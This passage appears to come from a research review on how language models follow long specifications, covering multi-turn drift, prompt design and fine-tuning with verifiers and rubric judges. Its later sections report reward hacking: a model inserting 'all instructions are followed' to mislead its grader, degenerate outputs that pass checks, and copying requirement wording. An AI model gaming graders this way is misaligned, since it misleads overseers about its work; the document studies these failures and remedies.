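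Xu and colleagues found no such decline in the program-checked part of *COMPLEXIF*. In conversations of four to ten user turns, the pass rate rose by half a point per extra turn, which is about one standard error. Models met constraints from the opening turn as often as those stated just before the final reply.

The difference between ten turns and fifty can be at most part of the explanation, since success in *SEQUOR* fell within ten turns of each replacement. A more likely reason is that a model's own replies, including its mistakes, stay in the conversation in *SEQUOR*, whereas the earlier replies in *COMPLEXIF* are fixed text from GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. Only the final reply counts in *COMPLEXIF*, so a model's own lapses cannot accumulate. *COMPLEXIF* also keeps only tasks that a strong model could solve. If long conversations were harder, this filter would remove the hardest of them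 and make the trend look flatter.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), which studied long chains of simple steps, found that a model's earlier errors in the context led to further errors, and that asking the model to check itself did not fully solve the problem. In summarising this line of work, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) adds that the effect appeared regardless of model size but disappeared in thinking mode, in which a model reasons before it answers. The tasks were lookup and addition, so applying these findings to rules of style and format is an inference, though a reasonable one. After several replies that break a word limit, a model is likely to write another long reply.

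The choice of models may also contribute to the difference. In *IHBench* (2026), a test of voice assistants, success fell with conversation depth in 24 of 26 configurations, and the average decline was about three times as steep for open-weight models. But nine of the fourteen models in *COMPLEXIF* are also open-weight, so this cannot explain the whole difference.

Users' requests can also lead a model to stop following its instructions. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B exceeded a word limit on the second and third turns as conflicting requests about style built up, and it recovered when the user restated the limit. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) found models violating constraints in six-turn conversations that filled at most 6.3% of the context window. The paper rules out forgetting as the cause at that length and suggests models may partly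 be adapting to the latest message.

### How far fading attention explains the decline

A common explanation for drift involves attention, which a network uses to weigh earlier tokens when computing scores for the next one. The weights add up to one, so if they were spread evenly, a fixed prompt's share would shrink in proportion as the text grew.

He et al. measured how much attention two small Qwen models paid to the constraints in the prompt while writing a 40-section diary. Attention peaked at the start of each new section. In one model, the peaks faded before the text became repetitive. In the other, an unusually large peak came just before the model skipped to the final section. He et al. describe this evidence as correlational and name other possible causes of the failures, including a shortage of long texts in training.

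Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, comes closer to a causal test. Xiang gave small models two different prompts followed by the same human-written text, so that any remaining difference in the network's internal state had to come from the prompt. The difference shrank as a power of the text's length:

difference ∝ t^(−α), with α between about 0.55 and 0.7 in trained models

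At α = 0.6, about a quarter of the difference remains after ten times as much text. Xiang then raised the attention scores of the prompt's tokens to cancel the dilution, and the decay stopped in a model early in its training. This is causal evidence about internal states, but the evidence about behaviour is weaker. A milder boost made models follow instructions better but also made them echo the instructions in their answers, and in multi-turn conversations the benefit was only a trend. Xiang also warns that attention weights alone are a misleading guide to how much information reaches the output, which is a reason for caution about the diary traces.

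A model can keep following a rule even as its internal trace of the rule fades, because the text it has already written can guide what comes next. For example, three pages without a comma make another comma unlikely. Training can also reduce drift. *DIAL* (2026), which trained models to express a chosen concept, did so over ten turns by adding earlier, unrelated conversation to half of the training requests. A second method in the study still lost the concept from the second turn onward. Dilution therefore probably contributes to the decline, but no experiment here shows how much of the drop in *SEQUOR* it causes.

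### Writing a long document in parts

Developers can avoid many of these problems by generating each part of a document separately. Mao and Chen describe early applications that worked this way because models could not handle a whole task in one call. For the safety manual, ordinary software would make a hundred calls, one per chapter. The software sets the number and order of the chapters, so the model cannot stop at chapter 10 or skip to chapter 40. Each prompt contains only the rules for its own chapter, and each output is short. This also removes one level of nesting, because "the second table of each chapter" becomes the second table of the response.

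Splitting a manual into chapters helps because each chapter can be checked and only the failures resampled. If each of a hundred chapters has an independent 95% chance of passing, the chance that all of them pass without resampling is only 0.6%. Allowing up to three attempts per chapter raises that chance to 98.8% and adds about five chapter generations on average. Resampling the whole manual until every chapter passed would take about 170 attempts on average. These figures assume a reliable verifier, so they apply more readily to a word limit than to a calm tone.

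Requirements on the whole document must still be met. If each of the manual's 100 chapters may have 190 to 210 words, the manual can have anything from 19,000 to 21,000. Software can keep a running total and adjust the later targets, but if the total must be exact, the last chapter must have an exact word count too.

Consistency is harder, because it depends on how chapters relate to each other. The recommended space around a heater might be one metre in chapter 7 and half a metre in chapter 40, and both chapters could pass their own checks. A verifier that checks one chapter at a time also misses repetition, such as the similar openings that a hundred similar prompts tend to produce. A program can easily search all 4,950 pairs of chapters for copied phrases, but finding the same advice in different words takes judgement.

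Including the earlier chapters in every prompt would help the model avoid contradictions and repetition, but it would also bring back the long context and any mistakes in it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports large gains from showing a model only its most recent turns, but a fixed window works only when later steps do not depend on much earlier ones, and chapters of a manual often do. A compromise is to give every call a short list of agreed facts, terms and examples already used. The list can prevent contradictions and repetition only for the items on it, so the finished manual still needs a check from beginning to end.

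## Writing the specification into the prompt

Changing the prompt is usually the easiest way to improve compliance. The heater manufacturer could reword the seven requirements for its recall notice, reorder them, add sample notices or rename the JSON fields. It could also ask for a plan before the notice, or allow more tokens for reasoning. None of these changes can guarantee compliance, but some improve it much more than others.

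Instructions seem to affect how a model produces its output more than how it processes its input. Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, found evidence of this by searching the layers of language models for information about the task the models were doing, using five tasks with yes-or-no judgements. If this is right, an instruction is one of many influences on which token comes next, and the others, including examples, field names and the model's earlier replies, can work against it.

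### Wording

A model that follows one phrasing of a request may not follow another. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* by extending IFEval, a standard benchmark of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check. Each of their test cases has ten closely related prompts, and a model passes only if it succeeds on all ten. Some variants rephrase the request. Others add a compatible requirement that the checker ignores, or change the original requirement, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words".

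GPT-5, the most reliable of the 46 models, passed 95.9% of the original prompts but passed all ten variants in about 78% of cases. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, lost 61.8% of its original score.

Much of the effect is the product rule again, so these drops are weaker evidence that models are fragile than they seem. Ten independent attempts that each have a 95.9% chance of success would all succeed only 66% of the time, and GPT-5 did better than that. Comparing these results with ten runs of the same prompt would show how much of the drop comes from the changes and how much from ordinary inconsistency.

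In a smaller experiment, Dong and colleagues took 48 prompts with a word limit and changed only the number, from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. With Qwen3-8B, changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many cases fail. Any text that meets the first limit also meets the second, so a harder requirement cannot explain those failures.

One possible cause is that models learn to associate sentence patterns with subject areas during training. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* found that this can happen, and that the association sometimes overrides what a prompt means. Neither study offers a general method for wording a requirement, but both are a good reason to test a prompt with several phrasings and several values for each limit.

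### Order and placement

The order of requirements should not matter, since a list means the same thing in any order. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, found that it did matter for six models from 2023 and 2024. They attached seven requirements to each of 200 tasks and ranked the requirement types by how often models failed them. They then compared 12 orderings, using an index based on every pair of requirements in the list:

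index = (pairs with the harder one first − pairs with the easier one first) ÷ all pairs

The index is 1 when the list runs from hardest to easiest and −1 when it runs from easiest to hardest. Seven requirements form 21 pairs, so a list with 15 pairs in hard-to-easy order and 6 reversed scores (15 − 6)/21, or about 0.43.

Most models did better with the hardest requirements first. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B.

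| Requirement type | Easiest first | Hardest first |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the response | 28.2% | 67.1% |
| Punctuation | 23.3% | 53.1% |
| Length | 27.5% | 30.0% |
| Keywords | 68.6% | 77.2% |
| How the response starts and ends | 62.9% | 57.4% |
| Content | 81.2% | 74.6% |
| Per-requirement rate, all types | 53.3% | 61.0% |
| All-requirements rate | 2.0% | 3.5% |

Based on the published rates, language and punctuation requirements produced nearly two-thirds of the net improvement, though they made up only a seventh of all requirements. Results for length requirements, which were just as hard to meet, barely changed. The best order therefore depends on which requirements are in the list, and even with that order, almost every output failed at least one of them.

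Vasileva found that a requirement's position had a negligible effect in newer models. Constraint Saturation Evaluation, the benchmark with up to twelve requirements, shuffles the requirements in every prompt, and the correlation between a requirement's position and its success had an average absolute value of 0.029. When the outcome is pass or fail, even a small correlation can correspond to a noticeable gap. The largest, −0.073 at five requirements, implies a difference of about ten percentage points in success rate between the first and last positions if the trend is linear. But the direction of the correlation varied with the number of requirements, so neither end of the list was reliably better.

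These two results are compatible. Vasileva tested whether early positions are better on average across 36 requirement types, while Zeng and colleagues tested whether hard types in particular belong there. Shuffling would hide an effect that helps some types and hurts others. The newer models may also be less sensitive to order. For the recall notice, moving the word limit to the top has no downside, but the evidence gives little reason to expect much benefit.

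Order has larger effects when a user states the requirements one at a time and the model revises its answer after each. Llama 3 8B and 70B then gained about 25 points in Zeng and colleagues' test when the hardest requirements came first. With the easiest first, Llama 3 8B met content requirements only 17% of the time, compared with 81% when the same list came in a single prompt. Its compliance with length requirements, which were usually among the last stated, was 63%, up from 28% with the single prompt. The model seems to have lost earlier changes as it revised its text to meet the latest request. If a specification is known in advance, it is probably safer to state it all at once.

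Other aspects of a prompt's layout can also affect how well a model follows it. Reicin (2026), in *Stress Testing Instruction Following in Large Language Models*, found that six open models became less accurate when a prompt made them jump between steps instead of taking them in order. In *IHEval* (2025), moving formatting rules from the user's message to the system message, where developers put standing instructions, lowered the average score slightly, from 85.9 to 83.5. The score fell to 59.5 when earlier parts of the conversation contradicted the rules.

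### Examples, and replies that contradict the instruction

An example can show a format that would take a paragraph to describe. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) found that adding one or three examples helped models keep to a specified answer format. But because the examples were questions followed by answers, some models answered in the right format and then went on to write new questions. Similarly, if every sample recall notice in the prompt concerns a fire, the model may become more likely to put "fire" in the hazard field.

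One bad example in a prompt can do disproportionate harm. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026), models had to infer a rule from several examples, such as which arithmetic operation a symbol stood for, and corrupting a single example could turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

Those models were given only examples. When a prompt also includes an explicit instruction, the examples can contradict it, and models have long struggled with this. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) included a task in which the prompt contained a repeating pattern and an instruction to break it. All the models did poorly, and among the larger ones only two versions of GPT-4 and one of GPT-3 ever succeeded.

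*Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) measured this conflict between instruction and pattern in 13 newer models. Each conversation begins with a user's instruction, such as to answer every question with "USA". Between 1 and 50 prewritten question-and-answer turns follow, in which the assistant answers "EU" instead. The user then asks a new question, and the model writes its own reply. The score is the share of conversations in which this reply follows the instruction.

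In five versions of the test, the reply is a fixed word or phrase. In eight others, the model has to write a different reply each time, such as a Russian translation of each question after a series of French translations. The table gives the average compliance rate over all conversation lengths and the number of contradictory replies at which compliance first fell to 50% or below.

| Model | Fixed reply: average | Fixed reply: 50% at | Varied replies: average | Varied replies: 50% at |
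|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | never | 70% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

General ability does not explain these differences. Scores on a hard science test and on a separate instruction-following test did not correlate significantly with compliance in either setting, though the correlation for the instruction-following test was close to significant for varied replies. Training appears to matter more. OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model with published training stages, averaged 4% on varied replies after training on example responses and 22% after further training on people's or models' preferences between responses.

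The content of the instruction also mattered. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 87% of fixed-reply instructions that agreed with its training, such as an instruction to say that the earth is round, but only 6% of those that contradicted it. For Llama 3.3 70B, the gap was one percentage point.

Camassa and Shiller attribute the better results with varied replies to the variety itself, since identical replies are easy to copy. To test this, they gave three models one task in which the replies varied but ignored the question, and another in which the model had to read the question but answer with one word. The results support the explanation for GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3 27B, but not for Llama 3.3 70B. The first two averaged about 9% with a fixed reply, 19% with the one-word task and over 60% with the varied text. Llama fell from 99% with a fixed reply to 51% and 73% in the two versions of the varied task.

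Following the pattern may not always be a mistake. In one conversation, after 43 French translations, Hermes-4 reasoned that the user had probably meant French all along, and the user had never objected. Camassa and Shiller therefore told six models that the earlier replies had been written in advance and that the instruction still applied. Five improved, but often not by much. Gemma 3 27B rose from 8% to 35% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 7% to 11%, so ambiguity about the user's intention can explain only part of the effect. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 100% to 52%, which Camassa and Shiller attribute to noise in a small sample, although a drop that large is hard to dismiss.

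Letting the models reason before answering helped more. GPT-5.2 rose from 57% to 92% with varied replies, and Hermes-4 from 4% to 60%. But reasoning didn't always help. In one case Hermes-4 wrote in its reasoning that the earlier answers were wrong and that it would answer "USA", then answered "EU".

These findings make it more likely that models' own visible failures contributed to the decline in SEQUOR's 50-turn conversations. Adding contradictory replies also lengthens the conversation, and Camassa and Shiller did not compare the results with equally long conversations full of compliant replies. But four of the thirteen models were at or below 50% after a single contradictory fixed reply, too soon for length to be the cause.

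Even one sentence can affect how a model applies an instruction. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) studied prompts that redefine a word and then use it in one sentence before the task. The models' behaviour depended on how that sentence related to the new definition, not only on whether the two conflicted.

The examples in a prompt therefore have to meet the specification too. A sample notice with a 163-word summary is evidence against the 150-word limit, so it makes sense to run the verifier on the samples before using them. In a chat, deleting or replacing a reply that broke a rule is probably better than leaving it in and repeating the rule.

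### Names of schema fields

The name of a JSON field can influence the field's value in the same way as a prompt, because the name comes before the value in the text the model is generating. Developers usually treat the name as a label for other software. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (Le, 2026) tested the effect of field names on school maths problems with seven open models. A mask forced each model to produce JSON with a field for working and a field for the answer. The first field was called either `steps` or "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps".

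The prompt describes the schema, and the mask enforces it. Le put the long name in neither the prompt nor the mask, in one of them, or in both. The table gives the share of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | Neither | Prompt only | Mask only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3% | 84.2% | 89.1% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.1% | 77.6% | 79.4% | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.4% | 77.0% | 69.8% | 76.7% |
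| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.5% | 63.5% | 48.5% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 23.7% |

Using the long name only in the mask lowered accuracy for two of the seven models, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, but both beat their starting scores when the prompt used it too. On a harder set of problems, the DeepSeek model's accuracy fell from 41.8% to 24.0% with the name in the mask alone and rose to 47.4% with it in both places. This is probably because a name used only in the mask conflicts with the field name in the prompt. Using the same name in both is a sensible default, although Qwen2.5-3B did worst that way on the school problems.

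The manufacturer could try renaming `summary` to `summary_120_to_150_words` and having its software restore the original name afterwards. Le's results don't show whether this would help with a word limit, because Le measured whether answers were correct, not whether outputs met a specification.

### Plans, output limits and reasoning

Asking models to plan first should help if they fail because they start writing before working out how the requirements fit together. Vasileva tested this on Claude 4.7 Opus, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro by adding a request for a plan to the prompt. The control had the same token allowance but no such request, since extra length alone might improve a response.

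Planning made almost no difference. The fitted curves for the per-requirement rate with k requirements were:

control: 93.0% × 0.948^(k−1)

with a plan: 90.2% × 0.952^(k−1)

At eight requirements, both give about 64%. GPT-5.5's rate of meeting every requirement even fell below 50% at seven requirements instead of eight. Two of the models followed the planning format every time and the third followed it in 56% of responses, so the overall result cannot be explained by models ignoring the request.

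The token limit did make a difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro's threshold rose from three requirements in the original test to five in the control, neither of which used a plan. Claude 4.7 Opus ranked tenth of the fifteen models with a limit of 4,096 tokens and second with 16,384. Some models had used up their tokens on reasoning before they finished an answer, so a higher limit may have helped mainly by letting them finish. Truncated output is therefore worth ruling out before anyone rewrites a prompt.

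Using more tokens to reason also helps. Xu and colleagues found this on the program-checked tasks in *COMPLEXIF* by running two models with reasoning off and on, and a third at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | Setting | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | reasoning off | 16.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | reasoning on | 28.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | reasoning off | 22.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | reasoning on | 37.6% |
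| GPT-OSS 120B | low effort | 12.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | medium effort | 16.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | high effort | 23.1% |

Reasoning raised the Qwen models' scores by 12 to 15 points, about twice the gain from increasing model size from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets a model plan around the requirements and check them before answering.

Vasileva's result suggests that checking matters more than planning. When a model plans the recall notice's summary, it can decide how many sentences to write, but it can't count their words until it has written them. A model that drafts the whole summary while reasoning can count the words and make cuts. This is only an inference, because the two studies used different models and Xu and colleagues did not separate the effect of reasoning from that of a longer output.

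Checking during reasoning can also fail. One of Vasileva's prompts asked for seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. Claude 4.7 Opus drafted them, counted the words and corrected mistakes, but its final answer had counts of 8, 9, 12, 20, 12, 10 and 9. Llama 3.1 405B passed without any visible reasoning by repeating its first three sentences in reverse order at the end, which was presumably not the intended solution.

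Reasoning also lengthened the Qwen models' average response from about 700 tokens to between 5,300 and 6,100. With reasoning, Qwen3.5 27B used roughly five times as many tokens for each task it passed, and it still failed more than 60% of the tasks.

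## Fine-tuning models to meet specifications

Developers can fine-tune the model instead of rewording the prompt. This continues its training on data chosen to improve compliance. The heater manufacturer could fine-tune an open-weight model on its own recall notices, but most users depend on the training the model's developer has already done.

Of the three main methods, imitation needs compliant answers to copy, preference training needs pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the model's answers.

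### Imitating compliant answers

In supervised fine-tuning, developers pair a prompt x with a compliant answer y and adjust the weights to reduce a loss:

loss = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − …

Each term in the training loss shrinks as the model assigns a higher probability to the answer's next token. Instruction tuning in the early 2020s used this loss, and later datasets added explicit requirements, typically three to five per example.

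*RECAST* targets longer specifications with 30,000 training examples. It derives requirements from existing answers, so at least one text should meet them all. Nine small programs extract measurable properties of an answer, such as its length and keywords. Language models propose further requirements, such as for tone, and discard any that the answer does not meet. Models then choose a coherent set of requirements, work them into the original prompt and write new answers. A vote among models selects the best answer.

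The table gives the all-requirements rate at four levels of difficulty, each with more requirements than the last. The first three rows are versions of Llama 3.1 8B with different training.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the dataset that *RECAST* started from | 19.5% | 5.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Imitation of *RECAST* | 18.5% | 9.5% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
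| Imitation of *RECAST*, then reinforcement learning | 17.0% | 12.5% | 7.5% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, for comparison | 22.0% | 19.0% | 13.0% | 13.5% |

The extra requirements in the training data helped at every level but the first. Judging from the scores, each level has about 200 prompts, so a gain of 2.5 points is only five prompts. The best trained model still failed more than 90% of the time at the two hardest levels. The paper's averages of about 31% and 32% for the *RECAST* models look better because they combine the rate of meeting all requirements with separate rates for program-checked and judged requirements.

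*RECAST* also reports no loss of general ability, but on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, the Llama model's average was slightly lower after imitating the *RECAST* dataset (32.1%) than after imitating the original dataset (33.7%). Reinforcement learning raised the average to 34.6%.

### Comparing better and worse answers

A 148-word summary and a 153-word one can be almost identical, and imitation gives the model no example of the second to avoid. Preference training supplies both. In the version that became standard around 2022, people chose between pairs of answers, developers trained a reward model to predict those choices, and reinforcement learning then trained the language model to score well on the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which followed in 2023, skips the reward model and works on the pairs directly:

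loss = −log σ(β × [gain on the better answer − gain on the worse answer])

The gain on an answer is the logarithm of its probability under the model in training, minus the logarithm of its probability under a frozen copy of the original model. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference between the two answers' gains. The loss falls as the better answer's gain increases relative to the worse answer's.

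A verifier can build the pairs without human labels. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) attached up to five requirements to each prompt, collected answers from five models, and paired an answer that met every requirement with one that failed at least one. Fully correct answers were hard to find because the five models met every requirement in only 6% to 26% of cases, mostly on the same easy prompts. Of the prompts that models got entirely right, 54% had one requirement and 2% had five. The method therefore produced the fewest training pairs for long specifications, where training was most needed.

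### One step of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning does not need a compliant answer in advance. When a verifier computes the reward, developers call it a verifiable reward. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which repeats five operations:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, using random sampling.
2. A verifier checks every requirement in every answer.
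3. A formula combines the results for answer i into one reward, rᵢ.
4. The software computes the answer's advantage, which is (rᵢ − mean) ÷ standard deviation, using the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.
5. An update to the weights makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more probable and those of answers with a negative advantage less probable. A penalty usually discourages the model from moving far from its starting point.

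Suppose a specification has 10 requirements, and a model writes four answers that meet 8, 9, 9 and 10 of them. The reward could be the share of requirements met, or 1 for full compliance and 0 for anything less.

| Requirements met | Average reward | Advantage | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
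| 10 | 1.0 | +1.41 | 1 | +1.73 |

With the average reward, the two answers that missed one requirement don't affect the update, which pushes the model strongly away from the answer that missed two. The all-or-nothing reward treats all three failures the same and reinforces only the complete answer.

Now suppose the answers meet 7, 8, 8 and 9 requirements. The average reward gives the same advantages as before, so the update reinforces an answer that still fails. The all-or-nothing reward is zero for all four answers, so the standard deviation is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Such groups are common when specifications are long. If a model meets each of 20 requirements 90% of the time, independently, about 60% of groups of four contain no answer that meets them all. With groups of 16, the size that Pyatkin and colleagues used, the figure is 13%.

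Neither reward indicates where an answer went wrong. If a recall notice fails because its summary has 163 words, the negative advantage applies to every token in the notice, including the correct batch number. Training can separate the tokens that affect the reward from the others only by comparing many answers.

### Requirements absent from training

By 2025, even small models scored above 80% on IFEval, which has only 25 types of requirement. Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that developers had trained for those types, so they built IFBench, with 58 new ones. One requires a response to contain twice as many declarative sentences as questions. The benchmark's 300 prompts come from real users' conversations, and people checked that each requirement suited its prompt. For training, the researchers wrote another 29 types and combined them with the 25 from IFEval.

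Their main experiment applied GRPO to Tülu 3 8B, an open model that had already been through imitation and DPO. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1% to 92.2%, and its IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%. Training therefore helped with requirement types that the model had not met, but it still failed more than half of them. The gains were uneven:

| IFBench category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 45.3% | 53.1% |
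| Format | 35.2% | 64.3% |
| Words | 7.0% | 48.1% |
| Sentences | 13.3% | 36.7% |

Variety in the training data helped. Training on up to five or six requirements at once improved results, even though IFBench prompts have at most two. The range of numbers in the training requirements also mattered. For example, a model trained on sentence limits from 20 to 40 did worse on limits from 1 to 20 than one trained on the tested range. Training on a wider range that included the tested one worked about as well as training on the tested range alone, and often better. This is a reason for the manufacturer to train on many different word limits, not only 120 to 150.

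Pyatkin and colleagues also compared GRPO with DPO on the same prompts.

| Starting point | Method | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | DPO | 76.9% | 25.2% |
| After imitation | GRPO | 85.8% | 28.6% |
| After imitation and DPO | DPO | 79.7% | 29.3% |
| After imitation and DPO | GRPO | 89.7% | 30.6% |

GRPO scored nine or ten points higher on familiar types but only 3.4 and 1.3 points higher on new ones. With 300 prompts, each IFBench score has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so this experiment gives little evidence that GRPO generalises better. GRPO reached 44.6% in the main experiment, which suggests the choice of training prompts matters at least as much as the algorithm.

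IFBench scores have since risen substantially. In *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters*, the Agents-A1 team at Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (2026) started with a 35-billion-parameter model that scored 70.2%. Imitation training on a broad mix of tasks, mostly long sequences of tool use, lowered its score to 68.7%. A separate version, trained with imitation and then with reinforcement learning on program-checked requirements and long documents, reached 82.0%. During reinforcement learning, the team discarded every group of answers that all earned the same reward, since such groups provide no training signal.

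High scores still leave failures, even in narrow tasks. OpenAI's training on schemas, for instance, reached 93% before the company added a mask.

### Rubrics as rewards

A model judge with a rubric can score qualities that a verifier cannot, such as a calm tone. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) developed a benchmark of 1,645 expert-written prompts, averaging six to ten criteria each, and a training method that uses rubrics as rewards. They fine-tuned one copy of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to write rubrics for new prompts and another to grade answers against them. Training on experts' decisions raised the grader's agreement with people to the level of OpenAI's o3-mini.

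A third copy then learned from those grades. The rate at which it met all requirements on the benchmark rose from 51.4% to 58.1%. The largest gain, from 42.4% to 51.5%, was on instructions in the system message. Its score on MultiChallenge, an independent test of long conversations, rose from 37.4% to 40.3%, while its IFEval score barely changed from 90%.

He and colleagues also tested the choice of reward from the worked example. They report 58.1% for an all-or-nothing reward, 53.6% for the average, and 55.7% for an equal mix of the two. They suggest that the strict reward directs training towards full compliance, and that averaging may pass on more of the grader's mistakes.

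Two results weaken the evidence for that ranking. The three category scores for the mixed reward average 52.8%, not 55.7%, which would put it last. The model trained with the average reward scored 49.8% on complex single requests, well below the untrained model's 60.7%, but 64.4% on instructions carried over from earlier turns, the best result of all. The all-or-nothing reward did best overall in this experiment, but scores did not improve steadily as the reward got stricter.

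Most specifications mix requirements that a program can check with others that need judgement, and training with rewards for both seems to work best. In *VerIF* (2025), a model trained with both program checks and a model judge scored 84.5% on IFEval. Training without the program checks lowered the score to 76.2%, and training without the judge lowered it to 74.7%, even though IFEval uses only program checks. On CFBench, a broader test, removing the judge lowered the score from 72% to 59%, while removing the program checks made almost no difference.

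A model trained against a model judge can also learn to exploit it. Early in their experiments, He and colleagues found the model adding claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the grader into giving high scores. They added two criteria to every rubric, one against self-evaluation and other odd additions, and one against answers that stop mid-sentence. They report that this solved the problem, but they support this with examples rather than a measured rate.

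A more accurate judge does not help if the rubric leaves something out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained model beat its original version when strong judges used the rubric, but lost when judges of the same class compared overall quality without it. The rubric rewarded complete coverage more directly than it penalised wordiness, irrelevance and factual errors. Similarly, a model trained to write recall notices could become repetitive if its rubric asked for a clear warning and a reason for the recall but did not penalise repetition.

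One remedy, *Rubric Dropout* (2026), removes a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the target keeps changing. To detect the problem, the method grades answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family. A widening gap between their scores suggests that the model is learning the training judge's weaknesses, whereas a constant gap might mean only that one judge is more lenient. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubrics before training starts.

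### Higher compliance, worse answers

The same loss of quality occurs when programs check the requirements perfectly. One of Pyatkin and colleagues' training prompts asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and required at least 972 words, several given keywords and at least six highlighted sections. Their over-trained model kept repeating the highlighted keywords and never solved the problem. The prompt's requirements concerned only form, so a correct answer would have earned no extra reward.

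After GRPO, Tülu's score also fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, in which a model judge assesses answers to ordinary requests. Pyatkin and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding a second reward from a general preference model. An answer that met at least one requirement gained 1 point if the preference model scored it above a threshold and lost half a point otherwise. This kept the AlpacaEval score at 31.6, but IFBench reached only 30%, so about three-quarters of the gain on that benchmark was lost.

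Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found the same trade-off in newer models. They measured compliance on IFBench and asked model judges to rate, from 1 to 10, how well each answer handled the underlying request. On one request with no added constraint, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check but scored 2.00. Among the leading models they tested, higher compliance tended to go with lower quality. That comparison cannot show that training caused the trade-off. However, they also compared three pairs of OLMo 3 models before and after reinforcement learning, and compliance rose and quality fell in all three, although the training also covered other tasks.

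Their explanation starts from Bayes' rule:

p(answer | request, requirements) ∝ p(requirements | answer, request) × p(answer | request)

A verifier stands in for the first factor but does not measure the second, which is how plausible the answer is given the request alone. Adding that plausibility to the reward fails because repetitive text is highly predictable and scores well. The CALIF method therefore uses two answers from the original model as reference points, one written with the requirements in the prompt and one without. A frozen copy of the model computes the average log-probability per token of these two answers and of every new answer, given only the request.

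| Plausibility of the new answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below the answer written with the requirements | Verifier's score |
| Between the two markers | Verifier's score, plus 0.1 if it is above zero |
| Above the answer written without them | 0 |

The next table averages the results over five small model configurations.

| Training | Compliance | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| Verifier reward only | 44.9% | 2.96 |
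| CALIF | 34.6% | 4.59 |

CALIF kept quality steady but achieved only 43% of the compliance gain. Some loss of quality may be reasonable when a requirement is awkward, since the judges rated how well an answer met the request without considering the requirement. However, on prompts where training turned a failure into a pass, quality fell by 2.05 points with the verifier reward and by 0.28 with CALIF. CALIF may have succeeded mainly on easier prompts, but such a large gap suggests most of the quality loss with the verifier reward was avoidable.

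CALIF also helped models meet requirements that programs had not checked during training. Across three rubric-based benchmarks, training with CALIF improved on the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training with the plain verifier reward did so in only 14.

### Copying requirements into the answer

Deriving requirements from an existing text, as *RECAST* does, can create another shortcut. If a source article describes students marching to the state capitol, the requirement may ask for the same thing, and a model can satisfy it by copying in the requirement's wording. Sharma, Kaur and colleagues (2026) studied this in *UNSPECIFIC*, using writing tasks with 39 requirements each. They checked each resulting article against the requirements, had a model summarise it to a quarter of its length, and then checked the summary. The summary should still meet requirements built into the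 main story, but not those met only by a stray sentence.

Given requirements derived from one news article, GPT-5 Mini met 89.7% of them in its full articles and 48.4% in the summaries. Llama 3 8B met 50.7% in its full articles and 15.2% in the summaries. Across the nine models in the final benchmark, summaries of news articles still met 28.4% of the requirements that the full articles had met, compared with 63.1% for summaries of blogs.

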